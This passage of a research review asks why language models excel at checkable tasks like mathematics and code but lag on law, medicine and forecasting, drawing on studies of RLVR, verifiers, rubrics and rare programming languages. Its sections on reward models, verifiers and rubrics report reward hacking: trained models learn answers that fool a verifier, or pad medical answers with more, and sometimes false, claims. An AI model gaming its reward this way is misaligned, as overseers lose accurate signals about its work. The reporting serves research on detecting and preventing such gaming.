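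The model trained on chat scored 79.2% on MATH500, although only 4.4% of the chat requests concerned mathematics. The model trained on mathematics with a checker scored 79.8%. This difference is too small to matter, since repeating another run with a different random seed changed its MATH500 score by 2 points. On AlpacaEval 2, the chat-trained model scored 61.2% and the mathematics-trained model scored 29.9%.

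These results weaken the simplest version of the verifiability account, in which models improve fastest at mathematics because a program can check the answers. Replacing the checker with a reward model on the same mathematics problems lowered the MATH500 score by one point, but it should have removed most of the gain if the checker were essential. Models also made large gains in conversation without a checker. Extending checkable training to more subjects did little for conversation by comparison. A model trained with a verifier on about 230,000 web questions scored 30.3% on AlpacaEval 2, almost the same as the one trained on 5,000 mathematics problems.

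Yin and colleagues suggest that a good reward model may favour correct reasoning because people tend to prefer correct answers. Or both kinds of training may mainly have drawn out abilities the model already had. Random rewards had a similar effect on an earlier Qwen model, and Yin and colleagues didn't train with random rewards to rule this out.

Their error analysis doesn't settle the matter. They report that reasoning errors on MATH500 fell from 26.6% to about 20%, while formatting errors were rare throughout. But they counted answers that repeated text endlessly or only restated the problem as reasoning errors, so part of the improvement could come from a base model learning to finish its answers.

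The main pattern held in several further tests. With an 8-billion-parameter model, chat training again came close to mathematics training on MATH500 (81.0% against 82.4%) and led by 28 points on AlpacaEval 2. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model gained only 3 to 4 points on MATH500 from either method, but it too did better at conversation after chat training. When Gemini 3.8 Flash replaced the original judge, the chat-trained model's lead on AlpacaEval 2 shrank from 31 points to 13, but the ranking stayed the same.

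The checker did help on the hardest problems. On AIME, the model trained on mathematics with a checker scored 14.3%, compared with 11.7% for the model trained on chat. Using both methods in sequence gave the best results on MATH500 and AIME. A model trained first on mathematics with a checker and then on chat with the reward model scored 83.2% on MATH500 and 48.8% on AlpacaEval 2.

These models are small, and each run lasted only 60 rounds of training, without the long reasoning that leading models use. A checker may matter much more in the far longer runs at leading laboratories. Toner notes that automatic grading makes such runs practical because their length then depends on computing power rather than the number of human graders.

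The conversation scores also measure preference, not truth. A judge model decided which reply was better, much as the reward model had done during training, and neither checked the replies against a source. The experiment didn't measure how many false statements the chat-trained model made or whether its replies acknowledged gaps in its knowledge. It therefore shows that training can improve conversation without a checker, but not that it makes open-ended answers more reliable.

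### Answers that please the judge

A reward model gives each reply a score that estimates its quality, and training favours replies with high scores. At first, better replies usually earn higher scores. *RubricArmor* (2026) summarises a 2023 study by Gao and colleagues, which found that training against a reward model beyond a certain point lowered quality, as measured by a second, more trusted reward model. The score rises while the quality it is supposed to measure falls, which researchers call *reward hacking*.

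When a model uses a checker to filter its answers, the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts, f, stays roughly constant. In training, f can grow, because rewarding a wrong answer makes similar ones more likely. As with filtering, the danger is greatest on problems the model can't yet solve, where every accepted answer is wrong.

*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes training a model for Indian languages against a judge that scored 90.8 on a standard test of reward models, ahead of a much larger judge with 87.3. But models generated the test's labels, and nobody had compared the judge with the preferences of people who speak these languages.

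On tasks that called for English, the share of replies in the correct script fell from 98.6% to 24.5% after the training. The model often copied the Indian-language source text instead. The judge also had no access to the model's hidden reasoning. When the developers rewarded the shortest reasoning, its average length dropped from 6,020 characters to zero, while the judge's score rose. Mixing in tasks with a proper checker didn't fix the problem, and the developers left this training stage out of the released model.

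A language model that judges answers may be harder to fool if it reasons before giving its verdict. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) trained such a judge on problems with known solutions. They then had it compare several answers at a time from the model in training, and used its rankings as rewards. This worked better than an ordinary reward model or a rule-based checker on mathematics and physics, and also improved instruction following, where no answer key exists. The judge did best when trained on answers from the same model it would later grade. A larger general-purpose model without that training was a worse judge.

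This method combines Toner's two routes, since skill at judging checkable answers carries over to tasks with no checker. But it is limited on factual questions. If the judge has never learned which county contained a farm in an old Arkansas case, longer reasoning won't help it recognise the right answer.

### Matching answers against a reference

The judge's task is easier if it can compare a response with a correct answer. Many questions in science, finance and other subjects have a known answer, but a rule-based checker can reject a correct response in an unexpected form, such as "4.9 N·m" when the answer key has "4.9 J". A language model can recognise that the two match, which lets developers use RLVR on many more questions.

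In *General-Reasoner*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected about 230,000 such questions from educational websites. They kept only those with a short answer that a model could compare with the answer key. Gemini 2.0 Flash then tried each question eight times. The team dropped questions as too easy if Gemini always got them right, and as probably faulty if it always got them wrong. A verifier with 1.5 billion parameters supplied the rewards.

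Training Qwen3-4B-Base this way raised its score from 51.6% to 62.8% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, and from 26.3% to 42.9% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The 16.6-point GPQA gain is probably exaggerated. Each question has four options, so the starting score was barely above the 25% expected from guessing. Yin and colleagues tested the same two models with different prompts and software and measured a gain of only 6.6 points, from 43.4% before training to 50.0% after.

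Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, measured how much a better checker improves training. In mathematics, rule-based checkers almost never accepted a wrong answer, but they rejected 14% of right ones on average. In general science, one common checker accepted only 47% of right answers. The team added a small language model to re-examine whatever the rules rejected. This raised the trained model's average score on mathematics tests from 55.0% to 57.3% and its score in general science by 3.6 points.

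The team then trained the verifier further, which made it better at classifying a fixed set of answers but worse as a source of rewards. After about 450 rounds, the model in training learned to give certain replies that contained no real answer but that the verifier accepted. Rewards rose sharply, while accuracy as judged by GPT-4o fell steeply. A verifier's accuracy on ordinary answers is therefore a poor guide to how well it will hold up when a model is trained against it. A verifier that output only "correct" or "incorrect", without reasoning first, showed no sign of this problem. This suggests that reasoning can make a verifier easier to mislead, even though it helped the judge in Aggarwal and colleagues' experiments.

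Verifiers also make ordinary mistakes, and their accuracy depends on the subject. For *VerifyBench*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) had experts label nearly 4,000 answers to university-level and competition questions. The best specialised verifier matched the experts' labels on 96% of answers in chemistry, 92% in physics and 89% in biology. It matched 89% overall, which implies roughly 79% in mathematics. Mathematics is usually the easiest domain to check, but complicated expressions can have many equivalent forms. General-purpose models accepted more of the right answers but also risked accepting more wrong ones.

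*Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025) describes a method that needs no verifier. It rewards a model according to how probable the reference answer is given the model's reasoning. The method matched or beat training with a verifier on MMLU-Pro and GPQA. It removes the risk that a model will fool the verifier, but it still requires a correct reference answer for each question. Neither approach can reward a good legal memo or a clear explanation to a patient, because these tasks have no single reference answer.

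### Scoring answers with rubrics

A *rubric* is a list of criteria for a good answer to one particular request. For a question about chest pain, it might say that the answer should list the warning signs of a heart attack and tell the reader when to call an ambulance. A judge model decides whether the answer meets each criterion. If w is the weight of a criterion and s is 1 when the answer meets it and 0 when it does not, the reward is:

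reward = Σ(w × s) / Σw

With a rubric, the judge doesn't have to form an overall impression of the answer, and developers can see why an answer scored well. Some rubrics also list things an answer should avoid.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on open-ended medical and scientific questions. They trained it once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three leading models then re-graded the answers against the same rubrics, but their grades did not affect the training.

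Training with the stronger judge improved the model's score on HealthBench, a separate medical test with criteria written by doctors. The score had reached 0.316 out of 1 and was still rising when training ended. With the weak judge, the HealthBench score peaked at 0.293 and then lost a quarter of its gain, although the scores from the weak judge kept rising.

To see why, the researchers looked at criteria that the training judge had recently begun to accept. In medicine, the three reference models unanimously rejected 39% of the weak judge's new acceptances early in training and 65% later on. In science, the share rose from 63% to 75%. With the stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28% in both domains. Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes, accepting answers that met only part of a criterion, crediting things the answer never stated, or treating a related point as the required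 one.

Even a judge that applies a rubric correctly can reward worse answers. The three leading models preferred the answers of the model trained with the stronger judge on 85.8% of prompts when they used the medical rubrics, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

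In the experiment, answers grew longer and contained more factual claims, including more false ones. The rubrics rewarded this because 90.2% of their weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% was for being correct or leaving something out. Suppose a rubric gives one point for each of nine things an answer should mention and one point for making no errors. A short, accurate answer that mentions four of them scores 5 out of 10, while a long answer that mentions seven but gets a dosage wrong scores 7.

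Mahmoud and colleagues caution that this link is a correlation, since they didn't retrain the model with different weights. The judges in the overall comparisons were models, not doctors, and may share each other's biases. They may simply have penalized long answers, although the increase in false claims suggests that length wasn't the only problem. If the finding holds more widely, rubric training could make a model's medical answers both more thorough and less reliable.

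Researchers are working on remedies. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly removes some criteria each round, making it harder for the model to tailor its answers to a fixed list. *RubricArmor* checks the rubric for flaws and repairs them before training begins. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Wang, Hao and colleagues gave judges known biases to study how a model discovers and exploits them, and to try to detect when this begins.

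Mahmoud and colleagues suggest giving more weight to errors and other faults. But a penalty for false statements only works if the judge can recognise them. For a rare disease or an obscure court case, the judge would have to know the facts already or look them up.

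## Comparisons that separate the explanations

Programming and mathematics have almost every advantage. Their training text is plentiful and fairly clean, models can run a program or check a proof, and developers can reward correct answers automatically. Success in these domains therefore can't show which advantage matters most. Tasks with only some of the advantages, such as writing programs in a rarely used language, are more informative.

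### Programming languages with little public code

A computer can run a program in an obscure language as easily as one in Python, but a model's training data contains much less of the obscure language. If repetition matters most, accuracy should fall as public code becomes scarcer. If clean text matters more, accuracy should stay about the same, since programmers mostly publish code that works, whatever the language. If the gap in accuracy comes from differences between the tests, it should vanish when the tasks are identical.

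Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota (2026), in *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?*, translated the same tasks into nine programming languages. The table shows results on their hardest set, which has 227 problems, for two OpenAI models that could not run their code. The second column counts public projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code.

| Language | GitHub projects | GPT-4o | o3-mini |
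|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 21,500,000 | 78% | 89% |
| Java | 18,700,000 | 59% | 86% |
| R | 981,000 | 55% | 80% |
| Lua | 517,000 | 65% | 69% |
| Haskell | 155,000 | 54% | 84% |
| Julia | 81,000 | 52% | 73% |
| Racket | 22,200 | 32% | 52% |
| Gleam | 2,900 | 1% | 0.2% |
| MoonBit | 400 | 1% | 1% |

The gap remained even though the tasks were the same. Poor translation is an unlikely cause, because Gleam's creator reviewed 50 of the translated tasks and found no major problem. The first stable versions of Gleam and MoonBit came out after both models' training cutoffs. About two thirds of GPT-4o's failures in these languages were syntax errors, compared with less than 10% in most of the other languages. The models often couldn't write a valid program, even for simple tasks.

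Once a programming language has more than about 20,000 projects, the amount of code matters less. R has nearly twice as many projects as Lua, yet models scored higher in Lua in 11 of 12 comparisons, which covered four models and three sets of tasks. Giagnorio and colleagues suggest that Lua benefits from its similarity to Python. Reasoning also helps in languages with some training text to build on. o3-mini and GPT-4o have the same training cutoff, but only o3-mini reasons before it answers. It scored 30 points higher than GPT-4o in Haskell and 20 points higher in Racket, but no better in Gleam or MoonBit.

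Adding training text raised accuracy without any rewards. After continued pretraining on 28 million tokens about Gleam and 14 million about MoonBit, open models' success on the hard problems approached 15%. Combining such a model with the changes that had taught another version to follow instructions raised success above 25%.

A larger model does not make up for missing training text. Form is a specialist language for long algebraic calculations in physics. In *LLM-Based FORM Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning* (2026), models with up to 756 billion parameters wrote no valid Form program on the main test unless they had the documentation.

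AA-Omniscience also divides its software questions by programming language. But Jackson and colleagues rescale the scores within each language, as they do within each domain, so their chart doesn't show whether models know more about Python than about R.

### Learning an unfamiliar language by running programs

None of these tests let the models run their code. If feedback from running code can replace missing training text, a model that can run programs should do nearly as well in an unfamiliar language as in Python.

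*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested this with programming languages deliberately designed to be difficult. Brainfuck, for example, has only eight symbols, which are used to move along a row of memory cells and change their contents. The best models solved all 80 of the benchmark's short problems in Python and JavaScript. In five of the difficult languages, the highest score was 11%, even with documentation in the prompt and, in some runs, up to five rounds of running and revising the code.

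In a second experiment, similar models had much more freedom. The coding agents in Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, could keep files from one problem to the next, run programs any number of times and submit each solution up to three times. The table combines GPT-5.4's Brainfuck results from both experiments.

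| Conditions | Problems solved, of 80 |
|---|---|
| One attempt, with documentation | 2 |
| Up to five rounds of running and revising | 5 |
| Unlimited runs, writing Brainfuck directly | 29 |
| Unlimited runs, any method | 79 |

In the last condition, GPT-5.4 wrote Python programs that produced the Brainfuck code. JavaScript and Rust worked about as well. Running code therefore let the model learn the rules of an unfamiliar language, but most of its success also depended on skill in a familiar one.

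Weaker agents gained much less, since feedback is useful only to a model that can turn it into a working method. Kimi K2.5 averaged 11% across four of the languages and GPT-5.4 averaged 99.7%, although they are less than two points apart on SWE-bench Verified. Raising the limit on test runs helped Claude Opus 4.6 but hardly helped Claude Haiku 4.5. Sharma and colleagues also gave weaker agents written advice based on the strongest agents' methods, but it made little difference. With a small library of helper code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from solving 12 Brainfuck problems to solving 64, while Haiku went only from 4 to 7.

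These results may explain why Lin and colleagues found so little benefit from test runs in well-known Python projects. If a model can already predict how the code will behave, running it adds little information.

The languages are hard as well as rare, so the low scores without test runs overstate the effect of scarce training text. Brainfuck has about 16 times as many GitHub projects as Whitespace, a language written entirely in spaces, tabs and line breaks. Yet Haiku solved 81% of the problems in Whitespace and 5% in Brainfuck.

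### Rewarding correct programs in rare languages

RLVR should raise accuracy in a rare programming language even without new human-written code. In *Agnostics*, Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, on about 5,400 contest problems. Their checker compared each program's output with the expected output, so it worked for any language. On a separate set of contest problems, accuracy rose from 11% to 23% in Lua, 10% to 22% in Julia, 10% to 15% in R, 1% to 7% in OCaml and 0% to 15% in Fortran.

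The training worked even where the model almost never succeeded at first. In Fortran, 0.09% of the original model's programs passed. Each group contained 32 attempts, so if all the problems were equally hard, only about 3% of groups would have included a correct program to reward. Training the same model on solutions by Claude Sonnet 4 raised its Fortran pass rate to just 3%.

Much of the improvement came from better command of the language. In a sample of OCaml programs, the share with syntax errors fell from 55% to 35%, and the share that misused built-in functions fell from 60% to 32%. Logic errors became slightly more common, perhaps because syntax errors had previously hidden them.

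Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues didn't compare these gains with those from training on random rewards, which can also improve Qwen models. Three models from other families improved too, though often by only a few points, and two smaller models didn't improve. They also cite earlier work in which repeating scarce code more often during pretraining brought only small gains. New text and rewarded practice seem to help more than extra copies of the same code.

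Laboratories probably train most on the languages that people use most. Popular languages would then have more rewards as well as more text, so the ranking of the nine languages can't separate the two causes. The training experiments are better evidence because each changed only one cause.

### Invented software packages

Programmers use *packages*, ready-made pieces of code that they install by name from a public registry, mainly PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. A package name is an arbitrary fact in a checkable domain, because a model can't work it out from a rule but a program can look it up in a second.

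If RLVR on programming tasks also improved recall, models should have invented package names less often as such training spread, because a program that needs a nonexistent package fails. If recall depends on repetition, models should keep inventing names, mostly in place of little-known packages. If confusing training text causes the errors, models from different companies should invent the same names.

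Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave five newer models the prompts from a 2024 study, without web search or the ability to run code. The paper first appeared in May 2026, and Churilov checked every package name against the live registries for a November revision. Invented packages made up 3.63% of package mentions for Claude Haiku 4.5, the lowest rate, and 5.02% for GPT-5.4-mini, the highest. The lowest rate in the 2024 study was 3.59%, for GPT-4 Turbo.

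Open models have improved a great deal. They invented 21.7% of package names on average in 2024, while DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model in the new study, invented 4.80%. The best commercial models have not improved and may have got slightly worse. The first version of Churilov's study used the older counting method and found rates of 4.62% to 6.10%. Some of the names it counted as invented were correct code, because a package's name in a program can differ from its name in the registry. Programmers install `PyYAML`, for example, but write `import yaml`. GPT-4 Turbo's 2024 figure probably includes some of the same counting errors, so a fair comparison would favour that model.

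All five models invented 104 of the same names. These are about 5% of the 2,282 invented names but 42% of the mentions of invented names, so the models are not simply guessing at random. More than half of the shared names differ from a real package's name by a single character. Churilov suggests that tutorials may use informal names for packages, or that models may apply a naming pattern too widely. The first cause would support the explanation based on inconsistent text, but the study provides no way to tell which is right. Every model also invented a larger share of its package names in Python than in JavaScript, perhaps because Python's package names follow less regular patterns.

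The study didn't measure how often real packages appear in the training text, so it doesn't test repetition directly. It also left out the strongest models of 2026. GPT-5.4-mini ran with minimal reasoning, which may have hurt its recall. The prompts have been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have trained on them, which would make their rates look too low.

A registry look-up would catch most invented names, but by November people had registered 25 of the 2,282 names, so a look-up would have wrongly accepted about 1% of them. At least one of the new packages contained malware. Attackers can register names that models tend to invent, a practice security researchers call *slopsquatting*. A successful installation shows that a package exists, but not that it is the one the model should have named.

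### The same facts in different human languages

The date of a battle is the same in English and Icelandic, but it appears in far more English text. A model that can use a fact equally well in any language should answer correctly in both, but if recall depends on how often the fact appears in each language, the model should do worse in Icelandic. Neither running code nor RLVR on programming problems would help. A model that gave the correct date only in English would have stored the fact but failed to recall it in Icelandic, much as Calderon and colleagues found with rare facts.

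Arčon, Klemen and colleagues (2026) provide related evidence in *Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages*, but they varied the language each question was about, not the language it was asked in. They used a database in which linguists have recorded grammatical features of 2,660 languages, and asked, for example, whether adjectives come before or after nouns in a given language.

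GPT-4o did best, with an accuracy of 37%, but it did no better than always choosing the most common answer. Models were more accurate about languages with large Wikipedias and other text collections, and the size of these collections predicted accuracy better than a language's location or family did. The best models of 2026 would probably score higher, which might also change the pattern.

This is evidence that the amount of text matters, but not necessarily how often the fact itself is repeated. A model that has read a lot of Icelandic could work out where adjectives go without reading a grammar book. Widely used languages may also have more of the common features, which are easier to guess. Arčon and colleagues describe a similar pattern in a 2025 study by Jumelet and colleagues, which tested whether 42 models preferred grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones in 101 languages. Accuracy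 rose strongly with the amount of web text in each language. Both studies concern knowledge of languages, so neither shows whether a model that knows the date of a battle in English can also give it in Icelandic.

### Using a computer through its screen

A program can check whether a model has completed a task on a desktop computer by inspecting the files and settings afterwards. The model also gets feedback as it works, because each click changes the screen. If either automatic checking or feedback were enough, models should have become good at computer use as soon as they were good at programming. If models mainly need examples to learn from, computer use should have lagged, because people rarely write down where they click. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) should produce rapid improvement, but only after laboratories start training on such tasks.

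Models did lag at first, as METR's 2025 time horizons showed. OSWorld, one of the benchmarks METR used, has 369 tasks. According to Steel.dev, people completed 72% of them in the original study, and the best early model completed 12%.

By August 2026, models had passed the human score. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) lists Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% when it could not write code to control the computer, and the best system at 90.2%. These scores come from a repaired version of the benchmark, for which XLANG Lab, OSWorld's developer, fixed more than 300 problems, including tasks that had stopped working because websites had changed. The human score comes from the original version, so it is unclear how far ahead of people the models are. The repairs alone could hardly explain a rise from 12% to 86%.

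Changes to the software around the model also affected some scores. The site gentic.news, which collects benchmark results, reports that Claude Opus 4.7 reached 82.8% after its zoom tool was fixed and its token limit per turn rose from 16,000 to 128,000. A better zoom tool could help a model click more accurately, and inaccurate clicking was the main problem on OSWorld in 2025.

Longer tasks are still difficult. Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* page describes a newer benchmark of 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. *OSWorld2.0* reports that GPT-5.5 levelled off at about 13%, counting only fully completed tasks. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) gives the same model 46.7% when partly completed tasks earn credit. Agents now fail mainly because they forget requirements, miss new information or don't check their work, and rarely because they can't operate the screen.

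By a rough estimate using METR's formula, a 13% success rate on tasks of 1.6 hours implies a horizon of about 11 minutes, up from one to two and a half minutes in early 2025. Newer systems are probably well beyond that. *AI Agents Reach 73% on OSWorld 2.0 Benchmark* (Cross, 2026) reports 73% for the agent Sai and 63% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it is unclear whether these scores include partly completed tasks.

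The rapid improvement fits Karpathy's view that models get better at checkable tasks once laboratories decide to train on them. It doesn't show that RLVR was responsible, because laboratories may also have collected recordings of people using computers or improved how models process images, and these scores don't separate the effects. The early lag shows that a task can be easy to check long before models are good at it.

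### Predictions and outcomes

Each cell in the table gives a prediction, followed by the outcome.

| Explanation | Rare programming languages | Invented packages | Human languages | Computer use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Less text, lower accuracy: found | Little-known names stay hard to recall: undecided | Less text, lower accuracy: found for grammar, undecided for the same fact | Few examples, slow start: found, but the cause is undecided |
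| Clean text | Accuracy holds up: not found | Models share wrong names: found, but the cause is undecided | No clear prediction | No clear prediction |
| Executable feedback | Test runs close the gap: found for the strongest agents only | Look-ups catch invented names: likely, but not tested on the models | No effect: not tested | Good from the start: not found |
| RLVR | Accuracy rises without new text: found | Fewer invented names: not found in the best commercial models | No effect: not tested | Fast improvement once training begins: improvement found, cause undecided |
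| Evaluation artifact | Identical tasks remove the gap: not found | Better counting removes the errors: found for about a fifth of them | Translation affects scores: undecided | Repairs and better tools raise scores: found in part |

Repetition in the training text is the best-supported explanation for differences in factual recall, although these cases support it less strongly than the citation studies by Smith and colleagues and others do. The training text limits what a model can recall. Reasoning gave o3-mini no advantage in Gleam, and the best commercial models still generate names of nonexistent packages about as often as in 2024, even though they are much better at programming. Inconsistent training text probably causes further errors, including some that many models share.

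Multi-step problem solving depends more on feedback and practice, if the model knows enough to begin. GPT-5.4 solved almost every Brainfuck problem by testing its work and using what it knew about Python, while weaker agents with the same tools failed. RLVR also improves such problem solving, though Yin and colleagues' results suggest that an automatic checker may not be essential.

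## How models perform in law, medicine, forecasting and research

Court filings, treatment plans, forecasts and research proposals all lack an automatic checker, but for different reasons. Anyone can look up a court citation in a minute, yet many people don't. A patient usually can't tell whether a treatment plan is sound and has to rely on a doctor. An election forecast has a definite answer, but nobody knows it until officials have counted the votes. Two good researchers may disagree about which experiment to run first without either being wrong.

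*Mapping the limitations of current AI systems*, a report by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) that draws on interviews with experts, treats several of these cases as one problem. It concludes that models match human experts in mathematics and coding but lag on tasks that are hard to verify. Its examples are strategic decisions, whose effects appear late and are hard to trace to any one action, and aesthetic or intuitive judgements. AISI mostly interviewed people who expect larger language models to be enough to automate most mental work, so general pessimism about the technology can't explain their answers. However, the results from 2026 suggest that the size of the lag depends on why a task is hard to verify.

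### What the five explanations predict

| Explanation | Nobody looks it up | An expert has to check | The answer arrives late | Experts disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Most errors concern little-known cases and rules | Models do worse on rare conditions than common ones | Background knowledge helps, but no text contains the answer | Models favour the view with the most text |
| Clean text | Models state real rules from the wrong place or date | Models repeat outdated advice | No clear prediction | Answers vary between attempts |
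| Executable feedback | Errors remain until someone runs the look-up | Errors remain until an expert reads the answer | Models can't correct a forecast in time | Models have nothing to correct against |
| RLVR | Good results on questions with an answer key | Good results on cases with a known diagnosis, worse on open-ended work | Fast progress, because past events can supply rewards | Slow progress |
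| Evaluation artifact | Error counts grow with use and scrutiny | Test cases make models look better than they are in practice | Little distortion, because live questions can't leak | Scores depend on whose standard applies |

Developers can use RLVR to train a model on forecasting by asking it about last year's events, provided that its training text and search results end before those events. The outcomes are already known, so a program can score thousands of forecasts at once, and developers don't have to wait a year to reward each answer. Strategic decisions are much harder to use this way, because a company that chose one plan never learns what another plan would have achieved.

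### Invented cases in court

In 2023 a federal judge in Manhattan, P. Kevin Castel, sanctioned two lawyers for filing a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that by November 2026 courts around the world had issued more than 2,000 decisions involving material fabricated by AI. The figure comes from a public database kept by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris. Most of the decisions involve people representing themselves. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reports that a separate British count reached 100 in October, but that total includes suspected as well as confirmed cases.

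These counts don't show how often AI gets the law wrong. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) describes Charlotin's database as a collection of court decisions. An invented case therefore enters it only if somebody notices the case and a court mentions it in a decision. Calculating an error rate would also require the total number of filings prepared with AI, which nobody knows. 2,000 decisions would be 0.2% of a million such filings but 0.02% of ten million, and either figure would be too low if courts missed most of the invented cases.

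The count can also rise even as models improve. Hicks cites a survey by the legal news service Law360 Pulse in which 96% of summer associates (law students working at firms) said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. If the number of associates and the errors per user stayed the same, that change would produce a fifth more errors. Judges and opposing lawyers have also learned to look for invented cases, so they probably catch more of them. This fits the prediction that error counts grow with use and scrutiny, though it can't show how much of the increase they caused.

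The high share of self-represented people is similarly hard to interpret. They may rely on AI more because they have no lawyer to ask, or lawyers may get just as many invented cases from their models but remove them before filing. If the second explanation is right, the models are equally unreliable for both groups, and lawyers only check the output more.

The databases also miss the errors that are hardest to catch. Hicks describes a range from fake cases to arguments that subtly damage the client's position. A fake case is easy to expose because a search for it finds nothing. But if a brief cites a real case and applies a rule from the wrong state, the court may reject the argument without anyone suspecting AI. The evidence therefore does little to test the clean-text explanation's prediction that models often state outdated or misplaced rules.

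To measure an error rate, researchers would have to give each legal research tool the same questions and check every authority it cites. They would need to count invented cases, real cases that don't support the claim and rules that a later court has overturned separately. Court decisions don't show how often today's legal tools are wrong.

They do support the prediction about feedback. Invented cases still reach the courts, even though the Free Law Project, where Hicks works, offers free tools for checking citations against court records, and a search takes far less time than writing a brief. A coding agent normally runs tests as it works, but a general-purpose chatbot may give the user a legal argument without searching for the cases it cites, and the user may not search for them either.

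### Diagnosing simulated patients

In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* in which its AI system, MAI-DxO, clearly outperformed generalist physicians at diagnosis. The system simulates a panel of doctors who work through a case step by step, asking questions and ordering tests before settling on a diagnosis. It runs mainly on OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, according to *MAI-DxO de Microsoft* (Blanco, 2026). The table combines Blanco's figures for the hard cases with figures for emergency cases from Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026).

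| Cases | MAI-DxO | Generalist physicians |
|---|---|---|
| 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

Physicians diagnosed 36% of the hard cases correctly when they could use books and the internet, and 22% when they couldn't. Looking things up seems to have helped, which suggests that part of their difficulty was recalling rare diseases.

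The physicians did 11 points better on the typical cases than on the very hard ones, but MAI-DxO did three points worse. One possible reason is that a medical journal chooses cases with instructive clues and describes them clearly, which may help a model more than it helps a doctor. Some of the published cases may also have been in the underlying models' training data. The emergency result is therefore more useful for judging how such a system might do in a hospital, and MAI-DxO still led by 33 points on those cases.

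Each case had a known diagnosis, so the researchers could grade answers against it. Developers can also train models on similar cases by grading their answers this way. Test results in the simulation provide further feedback by confirming or ruling out suspected diseases. MAI-DxO's success fits the prediction that models do well on cases with a known answer, but it doesn't show how well they handle medical decisions that only an expert can judge.

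The simulation uses solved cases, which leave out the many real patients whose minor illness passes without a firm diagnosis. Suppose two of every 1,000 patients with headaches have a rare and dangerous disease. A system that detects 83% of these cases, but also wrongly suspects the disease in 5% of the other patients, would on average find 1.7 of the two and raise about 50 false alarms. A test made up only of difficult diseases would reveal few of these false alarms, because suspecting something unusual would nearly always be right. The simulation's typical emergency cases reduce this problem, but they all have a known diagnosis too.

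A simulated patient's findings are also already described in words. In a hospital, somebody has to notice a rash, the patient may forget to mention a medicine, and a laboratory can mix up two samples. MAI-DxO chose tests with a lower estimated cost than the physicians did, but International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026) notes that this result also comes from a controlled simulation. A simulated scan involves no waiting and can't harm anyone. The physicians were generalists, and many of them would normally refer such cases to a specialist.

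Researchers writing in *Nature Medicine* raise the same concern about tests of medical AI in general, according to GMJ News' *Medical AI needs rigorous superintelligence tests, Nature Medicine warns* (2026). They consider current benchmarks inadequate for judging claims of medical superintelligence. Before hospitals adopt these systems, they want standardised tests that are built around clinical tasks and are as complicated as real care.

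### A summary tool in seven hospitals

Results were less favourable for Epic IP Insights, a tool already in use that summarises hospital patients' records for the doctors treating them. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) describes an evaluation of 706 summaries from 445 hospital visits across a group of seven hospitals.

The researchers built an AI detector that split each summary into single statements and flagged the ones it judged to be hallucinations. They developed it on 30 summaries and tested it on five more, where it agreed with physicians on 97% of 295 statements. It then flagged 11.8% of the 40,452 statements in the remaining 671 summaries, or about seven of the 60 statements in an average summary. The 11.8% is a share of all statements in the summaries, so it isn't comparable with AA-Omniscience's hallucination rate.

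The true share could be somewhat different, because the detector disagreed with the physicians on about 3% of statements. The tool's real rate would be nearer 9% if all of those disagreements were false alarms, and nearer 15% if they were all errors that the detector missed. Five summaries are also a small sample for checking a detector. And a slightly wrong date counts as much as a wrong medicine, so the rate doesn't measure how much harm the errors could do.

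The tool was also inconsistent. The researchers compared 385 pairs of summaries in which it had generated the second to replace the first, and only 38% of the pairs had the same meaning. Two summaries can differ and both be accurate, but a doctor who reads only one may miss something the other would have mentioned. On average the tool drew on 5.8% of the available notes. Hospital notes often repeat one another, so a good summary doesn't need all of them, but the fewer it uses, the more easily it can miss an old allergy or an unusual test result.

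These errors probably come from poor selection of notes and the lack of a step that checks each statement against its source. The researchers' detector shows that software can make this comparison, at least approximately. What the model learned in training has little to do with the errors, because a patient's record is private and new, and the tool has to find the facts in the notes it receives. Repetition in the training data can't explain a false statement about this morning's blood test, except perhaps where the model fills a gap with what is usual for such patients.

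Yesil Science also reports that 98% of the clinicians surveyed found the tool easy to use and 46% felt comfortable relying on it with little verification, but only 45% expected it to make them more efficient. A doctor can check a summary against the record, just as a lawyer can look up a case, but checking takes up the time the summary was supposed to save.

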